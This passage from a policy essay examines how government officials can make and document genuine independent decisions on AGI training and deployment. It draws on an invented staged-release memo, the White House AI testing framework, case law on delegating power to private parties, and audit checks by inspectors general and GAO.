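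The joint write-up would especially help an official who cannot judge a technical argument unaided. It shows which facts nobody disputes, so the official can concentrate on the rest. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* claims that presenting the issue this way helps the next manager decide more efficiently, even when the two sides fail to agree.

It is unclear how often dissent procedures change a decision. NASA's older briefing says there are numerous examples of dissents leading to improvements, but NASA was promoting its own process. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, looks at dissent channels across government and finds few public success stories. It also points out that some channels only report a dissent to leaders, while others investigate and reach a conclusion. The Coast Guard's chief engineer put his concerns about the National Security Cutter in writing, but construction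 began without anyone resolving them. An AGI agency should require a written answer to any dissent before the official signs.

The procedure should also be open to the operator's engineers, who are the most likely to know about a hidden flaw. Some agencies already let contractors' employees use their dissent channels, according to POGO. The contract should let these engineers write directly to the agency and forbid the operator from punishing them for it. The dissent section may still be empty only because people were afraid to write in it, so agency staff could privately ask each main tester whether they would approve the proposal, and record how many said no.

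### A one-page memo for the invented case

Suppose the official extended the operator's 14-day timetable to six weeks so that the six agency staff could rerun 30 of the 50 tests. The independent analyst is the agency employee who led the reruns. The net values come from the earlier comparison of full and staged release.

| Part | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can we cut the time investigators take to search the records in a fraud case from nine days to two, at a risk we can accept? | Official, before the proposal arrived |
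| Proposal | Open the system to 40,000 users in 14 days. All 50 results meet our standards. We put the chance of a serious failure at 1 percent. | Operator, unedited |
| Evidence | We reran 30 tests on the version proposed for release. Two results were wrong, and both made the safeguards look stronger than they are. We put the chance of a serious failure at 5 percent. | Independent analyst |
| Options | Staged release (500 users, then 5,000, then 40,000): 65. Full release: 50. Delay: 40. Refusal: 0. | Independent analyst; the operator proposed full release |
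| Dissent | Nobody has tried the monitoring with real users. It may miss failures. | Operator's engineer, signed |
| Decision | I approve release to 500 users and refuse the plan for 40,000. | Official |
| Reasons | I trust the 5 percent estimate more because it rests on reruns. At that risk, staged release is the best option if monitoring catches more than two failures in three. Twenty results remain unchecked, which is another reason to start small. | Official |
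| Conditions | Before release, the analyst will stage 30 harmless failures, and monitoring must catch at least 24. The release stays at 500 users until I approve the next stage. | Official |
| Changes after review | Users: 40,000 to 500. Time before release: 14 days to six weeks. Two results corrected. The monitoring trial answers the engineer's dissent. | Independent analyst |
| Prediction A | The safeguards will fail about 10 times in the first 10,000 requests. | Operator |
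| Prediction B | They will fail about 50 times. | Independent analyst |
| Reversal | I will end the release after any serious failure, or after 80 safeguard failures in the first 10,000 requests. | Official |

The official's passages are short enough to write in an hour or so. If an assistant drafts them, the memo should name the assistant, and the official should at least write the reasons personally. An official who can't explain the choice in a few sentences probably isn't ready to sign.

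The predictions concern small failures because predictions about serious ones would be almost impossible to check. A release will very likely avoid a serious failure whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 percent, so that outcome would provide very little evidence about whose estimate was better. Ten thousand requests, or 20 from each of the 500 users, should be enough to tell a rate of 10 small failures from a rate of 50.

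### The unpublished White House framework

The review framework under Executive Order 14409 shows how little outsiders can learn when the government keeps the whole record to itself.

The White House said in early August 2026 that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

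On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential, so outsiders did not know what standards the companies were supposed to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

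In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. It sued four federal bodies on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). By September 15 the government had released 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus read them and reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they were almost wholly redacted. They showed very little except that two senior White House technology officials were part of the discussion.

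The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on whether the law allows this.

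The government did provide an index that dates and describes the 30 records. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The only record that the government cites on its legal authority is a May 24 draft of the executive order, written nine days before President Trump signed the final version. In the other 28, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The earliest of these is from June 25, so officials may have been clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

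The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. The AI companies probably supplied those lists, and if so, they largely set the options that officials chose from. The government could publish how many names officials added or removed, without identifying anybody, to give some idea of how much the officials decided for themselves.

It is also unclear who shaped the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They reportedly wanted developers to be able to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference. The White House accepted this. Consulting companies is normal, and the White House may have been right to agree, but Congress can't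 judge the change without a record of what the draft said and who asked for something different.

### What a classified file could still show

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that early knowledge of new models could help the US with cyber attack and defence, and that any government would want to keep such knowledge private. Publishing the tests would let developers train models to pass them. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model, and the companies' customer lists are commercially sensitive.

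None of these reasons applies to the whole file. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for targeted restrictions and says nothing justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. This argument is mostly persuasive, although a precise threshold might reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA.

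In the invented case, the agency could publish a summary saying that it refused a release to 40,000 users and approved one to 500. It could also disclose that its staff reran 30 of the operator's 50 tests and found two errors, that one engineer dissented, and that the official would have to approve any expansion. These facts would give an attacker very little help. They would show the public that the official had a choice and changed the proposal, but would not show whether the choice was wise.

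Members of Congress and staff with security clearances could check the summary against the full file, including the test results and the dissent, even if the file is classified. Yet TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* describes Congress as uninformed about the White House framework too. An AGI agency should send its congressional committees the summary and the full file together, so that they can object if the summary is too flattering.

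Someone outside the agency should also keep a copy of whatever it publishes. In May 2026, a week after the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, the details had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The reason was unclear.

### Justifications written afterwards

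One objection is that an official who has already decided can produce an excellent file afterwards. Staff who know what auditors look for could quickly invent a few alternatives and a credible disagreement. The Nimrod's safety case showed that people can produce a lot of paperwork without thinking hard about the danger. Officials who fear later readers might even hold the real discussion by telephone.

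These drawbacks are a good reason to keep full records only for major decisions, such as a new training run, a first release or wider permissions. Candid drafts can also go to Congress without being published. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts internal deliberation, and the government is using that exemption to withhold the White House framework.

Some entries are also much harder than others to invent later:

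| Entry | Why it is hard to fake afterwards | How someone could still manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | A records officer outside the project receives a copy at each stage | Staff hold the real discussion elsewhere |
| The operator's first proposal | The operator has its own copy | The operator asks for 60,000 users so that the official can "reduce" it to 40,000 |
| Rejected options | Named people did the work and can answer questions about it | Staff analyse an option that nobody would choose |
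| Predictions | Nobody knew the outcome when they made them | The authors predict only what is almost certain |
| Signed dissent | The dissenter can confirm it | Managers discourage people from dissenting |

The dates are reliable only if project staff cannot change them. Staff could send the records officer a hash of each draft on the day they write it. The officer could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the draft, without needing to read a classified document.

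The official's reasons are the easiest entry to fake, and they will often be the best written part of the file. An auditor should read them last and compare them with the dated entries. If the official cites a 5 percent risk of failure, but that figure first appears in a draft from the week after the official signed, it cannot have been the reason for signing.

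## Checking afterwards whether the government made the decision

Even a complete file proves little until somebody independent tests it. Courts and auditors could both do this in principle. A judge mainly checks whether the official had the legal power to decide and used it, while GAO's auditors also check whether the official could have reached a different answer.

### What judges may ask an official

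In the 1930s the secretary of agriculture set the maximum rates that livestock brokers could charge at stockyards. The brokers filed 50 lawsuits, claiming that the secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew only what his department's employees had told him. A trial court struck out those claims, but in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to answer them. The law required a hearing before any order, and the secretary's description of his procedure was not conclusive. Subordinates could collect and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it.

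The case returned to the Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), and the justices threw out the order because the brokers had not received the full hearing that the law required. Staff who had argued the government's side also drafted the findings, and the secretary signed them with a few changes to the rates. The brokers never had a chance to respond to the draft.

The brokers' lawyers questioned the secretary at trial about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In 1941, ruling on the dispute for the fourth time, the Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed this. It has since accepted some exceptions. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to question an official who made formal findings at the time, but a court may question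 officials who made none.

An official may therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but a court will rarely ask whether they did. The duty might not even apply to decisions about an AGI system, because the *Morgan* rulings depended on a law that required a hearing, and the government would not normally hold one before deciding to train or deploy a model.

### When advice becomes delegation

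The secretary's advisers worked for him, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered decisions made by outsiders in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to share with new rivals. The FCC had to consider whether the rivals would be "impaired" without those parts. For some parts, it let state commissions decide whether rivals would be impaired in each market. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no guarantee of getting one.

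The court struck the arrangement down. It presumed that an agency may hand decisions to its own subordinates, because the agency remains responsible for them, but it required evidence of Congress's permission before an agency hands decisions to outsiders. Outsiders may pursue different goals, a risk the judges called "inherent in any principal-agent relationship", and may make it harder for the public to know whom to blame. In its 2011 policy letter, OFPP rejected a test based on similar concerns.

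Outsiders may still contribute to an agency's decision. An agency can make its permission depend on somebody else's, as when the superintendent of a national seashore required drivers to get a permit from the neighbouring town first. It can hire a contractor to gather facts, and it can take advice as long as it makes the final decision itself. But the D.C. Circuit warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice, and that "vague or inadequate assertions of final reviewing authority" will not make an unlawful arrangement lawful.

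Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with bringing order to case law he had found confusing. The opinion still leaves an AGI operator's position uncertain. An operator that runs tests chosen by officials is gathering facts. If it also decides which scores count as safe and whether the model has reached them, its work looks more like that of the state commissions, which applied the FCC's general standard to particular markets. An important difference is that an official signs the decision the operator prepares, while the states' decisions could take effect without the FCC's approval.

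### The charge on telephone bills

A more recent case tested how much that approval has to involve. American telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC sets the rate every quarter by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue. If the rate is 25 percent, a company that expects $100 million in revenue owes $25 million, which it may pass on to its customers.

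A private, non-profit company produces the projections. It adds up the revenue estimates telephone companies submit and projects the cost of the subsidies under the FCC's rules. The FCC receives the expense figures at least 60 days before the quarter and the revenue figures at least 30 days before. It reviews the projections, calculates the charge and publishes it. If the FCC does nothing for the next 14 days, the charge is "deemed approved" under its regulations.

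In December 2021 the FCC proposed a charge of 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, joined a telephone company and several consumers in asking the FCC to set it at zero. The FCC did not act on their comments, so the charge took effect, and they challenged it in court.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the challengers by nine votes to seven in July 2024. It held that in practice the private company set the charge, "subject only to FCC's rubber stamp", according to Communications Daily's *5th Circuit Sides With Consumers' Research in USF Contributions Challenge* (2024). The judges pointed out that the FCC had no documented process for checking the company's work and had never substantively revised the company's proposed charge before the lawsuit. CommLawCenter (2024) reports that they called the result a de facto abdication. They ruled that the company's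 role was unconstitutional in combination with the broad power that Congress had given the FCC, but did not decide whether it was unconstitutional by itself.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on a 1940 case about boards of coal companies that proposed minimum prices to a government agency. The Court had approved that arrangement because the agency could accept, reject or change the prices.

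Kagan found that the FCC controlled its company just as firmly. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, and if a rule is unclear, it must ask the FCC what to do. She accepted the 14-day provision because by then the FCC had already reviewed the figures and published the charge.

The challengers also argued that the FCC approved the projections too automatically. Kagan answered that a private party's recommendation must not take effect without the agency's agreement, but that this agreement can count "regardless of how freely given", so the number of revisions was not the legal question. She added that few revisions need not mean the FCC was inattentive. The company may have shared its figures with the FCC informally and corrected them before publication, as former commissioners told the Court. Or there may have been little to dispute,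 because the FCC's rules left the company little discretion.

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented on a different ground, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He regarded the charge as a tax and argued that Congress had to set the rate itself, or perhaps a cap on it. The rate had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025 without any change in the law. Because Gorsuch found the scheme unconstitutional on that ground, he did not decide whether the FCC had given the private company too much power. He noted that most of the company's directors represented groups with a financial interest in larger subsidies, but neither the challengers nor the lower court had relied on that.

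No justice therefore adopted the Fifth Circuit's view of the rubber stamp. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the majority, doubted whether the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating power to private parties. The challengers did not argue that the FCC lacked Congress's permission to use the company, so the Court did not need to rule on that argument. The 2004 decision was based on it and therefore probably still stands.

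### Why GAO's test is stricter, and why courts may never hear the case

In the invented case, the operator could not open the system to 40,000 users until the official signed. That arrangement would probably satisfy the Supreme Court, even if nobody at the agency had read the 50 results, but it would probably fail GAO's test because six staff with 14 days and a single plan had little chance to develop other options.

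The difference makes some sense. A constitutional ruling could end similar arrangements throughout the government, including many that work well. GAO can be more demanding because it only makes recommendations. But an agency should not cite a win in court as proof that its officials exercised judgement.

The telephone scheme might do fairly well under GAO's test, because the FCC wrote the rules that determine most of the spending and so could presumably have developed alternatives. GAO would have been more concerned about the lack of a documented check. An AGI operator that chooses the tests, interprets the results and writes the options has a much larger role than a company that estimates costs under someone else's rules. A future court could be stricter for that reason, although Kagan's sentence about agreement is broad enough that the government could rely on it.

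A court might never review a secret AGI decision. To sue in federal court, a person generally has to show a concrete injury. The challengers in the telephone case had paid the charge, which the FCC published every quarter. People outside an AGI project might not know that an official had approved a training run, let alone be able to show that it harmed them. The operator would know, but it would have no reason to sue over a decision it had recommended. If somebody else sued, the government could ask the court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

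Courts are also slow. The Supreme Court ruled three and a half years after the FCC proposed the charge, which applied for only three months. The Court could still hear the case because the challengers would face a similar charge again. By the time a court ruled on an AGI system, the government might have replaced the model and changed how it approves new ones.

A person harmed by a deployed system might have a better chance in court. For example, somebody wrongly accused of fraud because of its output could challenge the accusation. But the judge would probably decide that case based on how the agency had treated the person, and might never need to ask who had really decided to release the system.

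### Five checks for an auditor

An auditor does not have to wait for a lawsuit, and may ask the official questions that the 1941 ruling bars in most court cases. The warning signs from earlier audits can help the auditor choose which decisions to examine. The auditor could then carry out the checks below, which are applied to the one-page memo from the invented case.

The auditor should compare the operator's first proposal with the approval and list the changes that affect who may use the system, what it may do, how much risk the official accepted, or what happens if it fails. The auditor should then find out who asked for each change. In the memo, the cut from 40,000 users to 500 followed from tests that agency staff had rerun, which is good evidence of independent judgement. If the operator had proposed the cut after finding a fault, it would have been just as sensible but would not be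 evidence of the agency's judgement.

The auditor should interview the staff separately and ask, for example, when they learned what the operator wanted, which result worried them most, and what they thought would happen if the official refused. If all six say that nobody thought refusal was possible, its inclusion in the list of options is little evidence that it was a real choice. The auditor should also interview the operator's engineers, who may know whether the company expected any resistance. People tend to remember themselves as more independent than they were, so the auditor should compare the answers with the dated drafts.

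**The auditor should ask staff to rework the main result, using the people who worked on the decision where possible.** Newer staff may be more or less capable. In the memo, the main result is the 5 percent risk of a serious failure, because the official would have preferred full release if the risk were 1 percent. The staff should have the raw logs and enough time, but no help from the operator. Their figure can differ from 5 percent if they can explain why. If they can only repeat the operator's calculation, they probably could not have judged it when the official signed.

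**The auditor should trace one option back to its author.** The auditor should choose the option, because the agency would offer its best example. If the option is staged release, the auditor should find the first draft that mentions it, ask the draft's author where the idea came from, and check the source of each estimate. Even if an agency employee wrote the option, they may have used only the operator's figures for its benefits, cost and delay, which would have given the operator a good deal of control over how attractive it looked.

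**A reviewer can check whether anybody enforced the conditions.** The official limited the release to 500 users and required a trial of the monitoring first. The system's access logs should show how many people had accounts on each date, and there should be results from the trial. If the logs show 2,000 users in the second month and the official never approved another stage, the operator made that deployment decision itself, even if the official wrote the memo carefully.

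An agency could fail one of these checks for an innocent reason. The most serious failure is probably when staff cannot rework the main result, because they had no good way to know whether to accept it. The auditor should not count a bad outcome as a failed check, since officials can make a decision entirely by themselves and still be wrong.

### What the number of changes can prove

A simpler check is to count how often an official changes the operator's recommendations, but an official who judges each one independently could also make no changes in a small number of decisions. If such an official would change 10 percent of recommendations, the chance of no changes in *n* decisions is 0.9 to the power *n*. The table also shows the chance for an official who would change 30 percent.

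| Decisions | Chance of no changes, if the official would alter 10% | Chance of no changes, if the official would alter 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 40 | 1.5% | Under 0.1% |

Forty approvals without a change would be hard to explain as luck, but an independent official of the first type would approve five without a change more often than not. If an auditor at first thought the official equally likely to be independent in this sense or to approve everything, five unchanged approvals would lower the chance of independence only from 50 to 37 percent. The chance of an independent official of this type producing an unbroken record of approvals would fall below 5 percent only after 29 in a row.

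An AGI project might make only a few major decisions a year, so the auditor could wait a decade for 29. The auditor could instead count the separate choices within each decision, such as the number of users, the permissions and the length of the trial. But an official who trusts the operator's view of the risk will probably accept most of the choices that follow from it, so five decisions with eight choices each would provide far fewer than 40 independent observations.

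A long record also doesn't show why the official made no changes. The FCC had received roughly 90 quarterly projections before the lawsuit. If it had a 10 percent chance of changing each one, the chance of no substantive revision was less than one in 10,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Kagan's explanations, informal corrections and narrow instructions, remain possible. The operator may also have adjusted its proposals because it expected the official to refuse anything else.

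Frequent changes to a contractor's drafts can make an official look more independent than they are. An official who wanted to appear independent could make a small cut every time, such as from 40,000 users to 38,000, with almost no effect on the operator.

The auditor can get more evidence by testing agency staff. For example, the auditor could alter ten important figures in an old file and give it to staff who have not seen the original. If they find eight of the errors, they are probably capable of checking the operator's work, but if they find only one, it would be hard to believe that they checked the real files properly. Staff may do better on the test than in their everyday work because they know they are being tested.

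### Who should do the checking

An agency's inspector general could start these checks soonest. Inspectors general work inside their agencies and can subpoena documents from contractors. For an AGI project, the inspector general would need automatic notice of every scaling and deployment decision, direct access to the government's copy of the logs, and evaluators who don't work for the operator. The main weakness is that inspectors general have limited independence. The heads of the Defense Department and some other departments can block an audit on national security grounds, although they must tell Congress. The President can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

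GAO is better protected because it works for Congress, and it has decades of experience with this question. It would need auditors with the right clearances, the full decision file, and permission to interview the operator's employees as well as the agency's. GAO has broad legal access to agency records and can sue for them, but it cannot sue for certain intelligence records. A law creating an AGI project should therefore name GAO and state that its access covers model evaluations, including those on the operator's computers.

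Congressional committees can compel officials and company executives to testify, and Congress controls the project's money. Committee members and cleared staff would need the classified file, and probably someone to explain it. They may also care more about whether a decision was popular than about who made it. The committee investigation of Aduhelm was thorough, but its report came out 18 months after the FDA approved the drug.

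A reasonable division of the work would have the inspector general check each major decision within about 30 days, GAO examine a few in depth each year, and the committees follow up on anything the agency refused to fix. All three would depend on the operator's records, so the contract should require the operator to cooperate with them and to keep the records for several years after the contract ends.

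### Reopening the decision

If a check finds that officials did not really decide, the government should make a new decision, even though the finding does not show that the old one was wrong. Agency staff would first prepare their own analysis and at least one workable alternative. Preferably, a more senior official would then decide, since the person who signed the first decision has an obvious reason to confirm it.

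For most deployments, the agency should freeze the number of users and the system's permissions while the new official reconsiders the approval. Shutting the system down at once could harm people who rely on it and push the official towards approving it again, just as an unattractive fallback helps a proposer. Letting the operator keep expanding would make the review pointless. The agency should also give the official a deadline of perhaps 60 days. If the deadline passes without a decision, the release could shrink to its last properly approved stage. The auditor should be able to recommend an immediate halt if the review has uncovered a serious danger.

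Reopening a scaling decision is harder because nobody can undo a finished training run. Afterwards, the official can still refuse to deploy the new model, keep its weights under tighter security, or postpone the next run. The inspector general should therefore check scaling decisions while the run is under way, ideally at a planned pause, when stopping would cost least.

The agency may also need to change the arrangement that produced the decision. It could go back to choosing the tests itself, hire another evaluator, or withhold part of the operator's fee if the operator concealed results. If the problem was that the agency had too few staff, penalising the operator would not fix it. Congress might have to fund more staff or allow fewer decisions each year.

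Congress should write the duty to reopen decisions into law, because agencies can decline an auditor's recommendations, as Homeland Security did in 2020. The law should also cover cases in which the auditor cannot tell who made the decision, as GAO often could not. Otherwise, an agency could avoid a second decision by keeping poor records. An important gap in the records should therefore be enough to reopen the decision, unless the agency can fill it with evidence from the time the decision was made.
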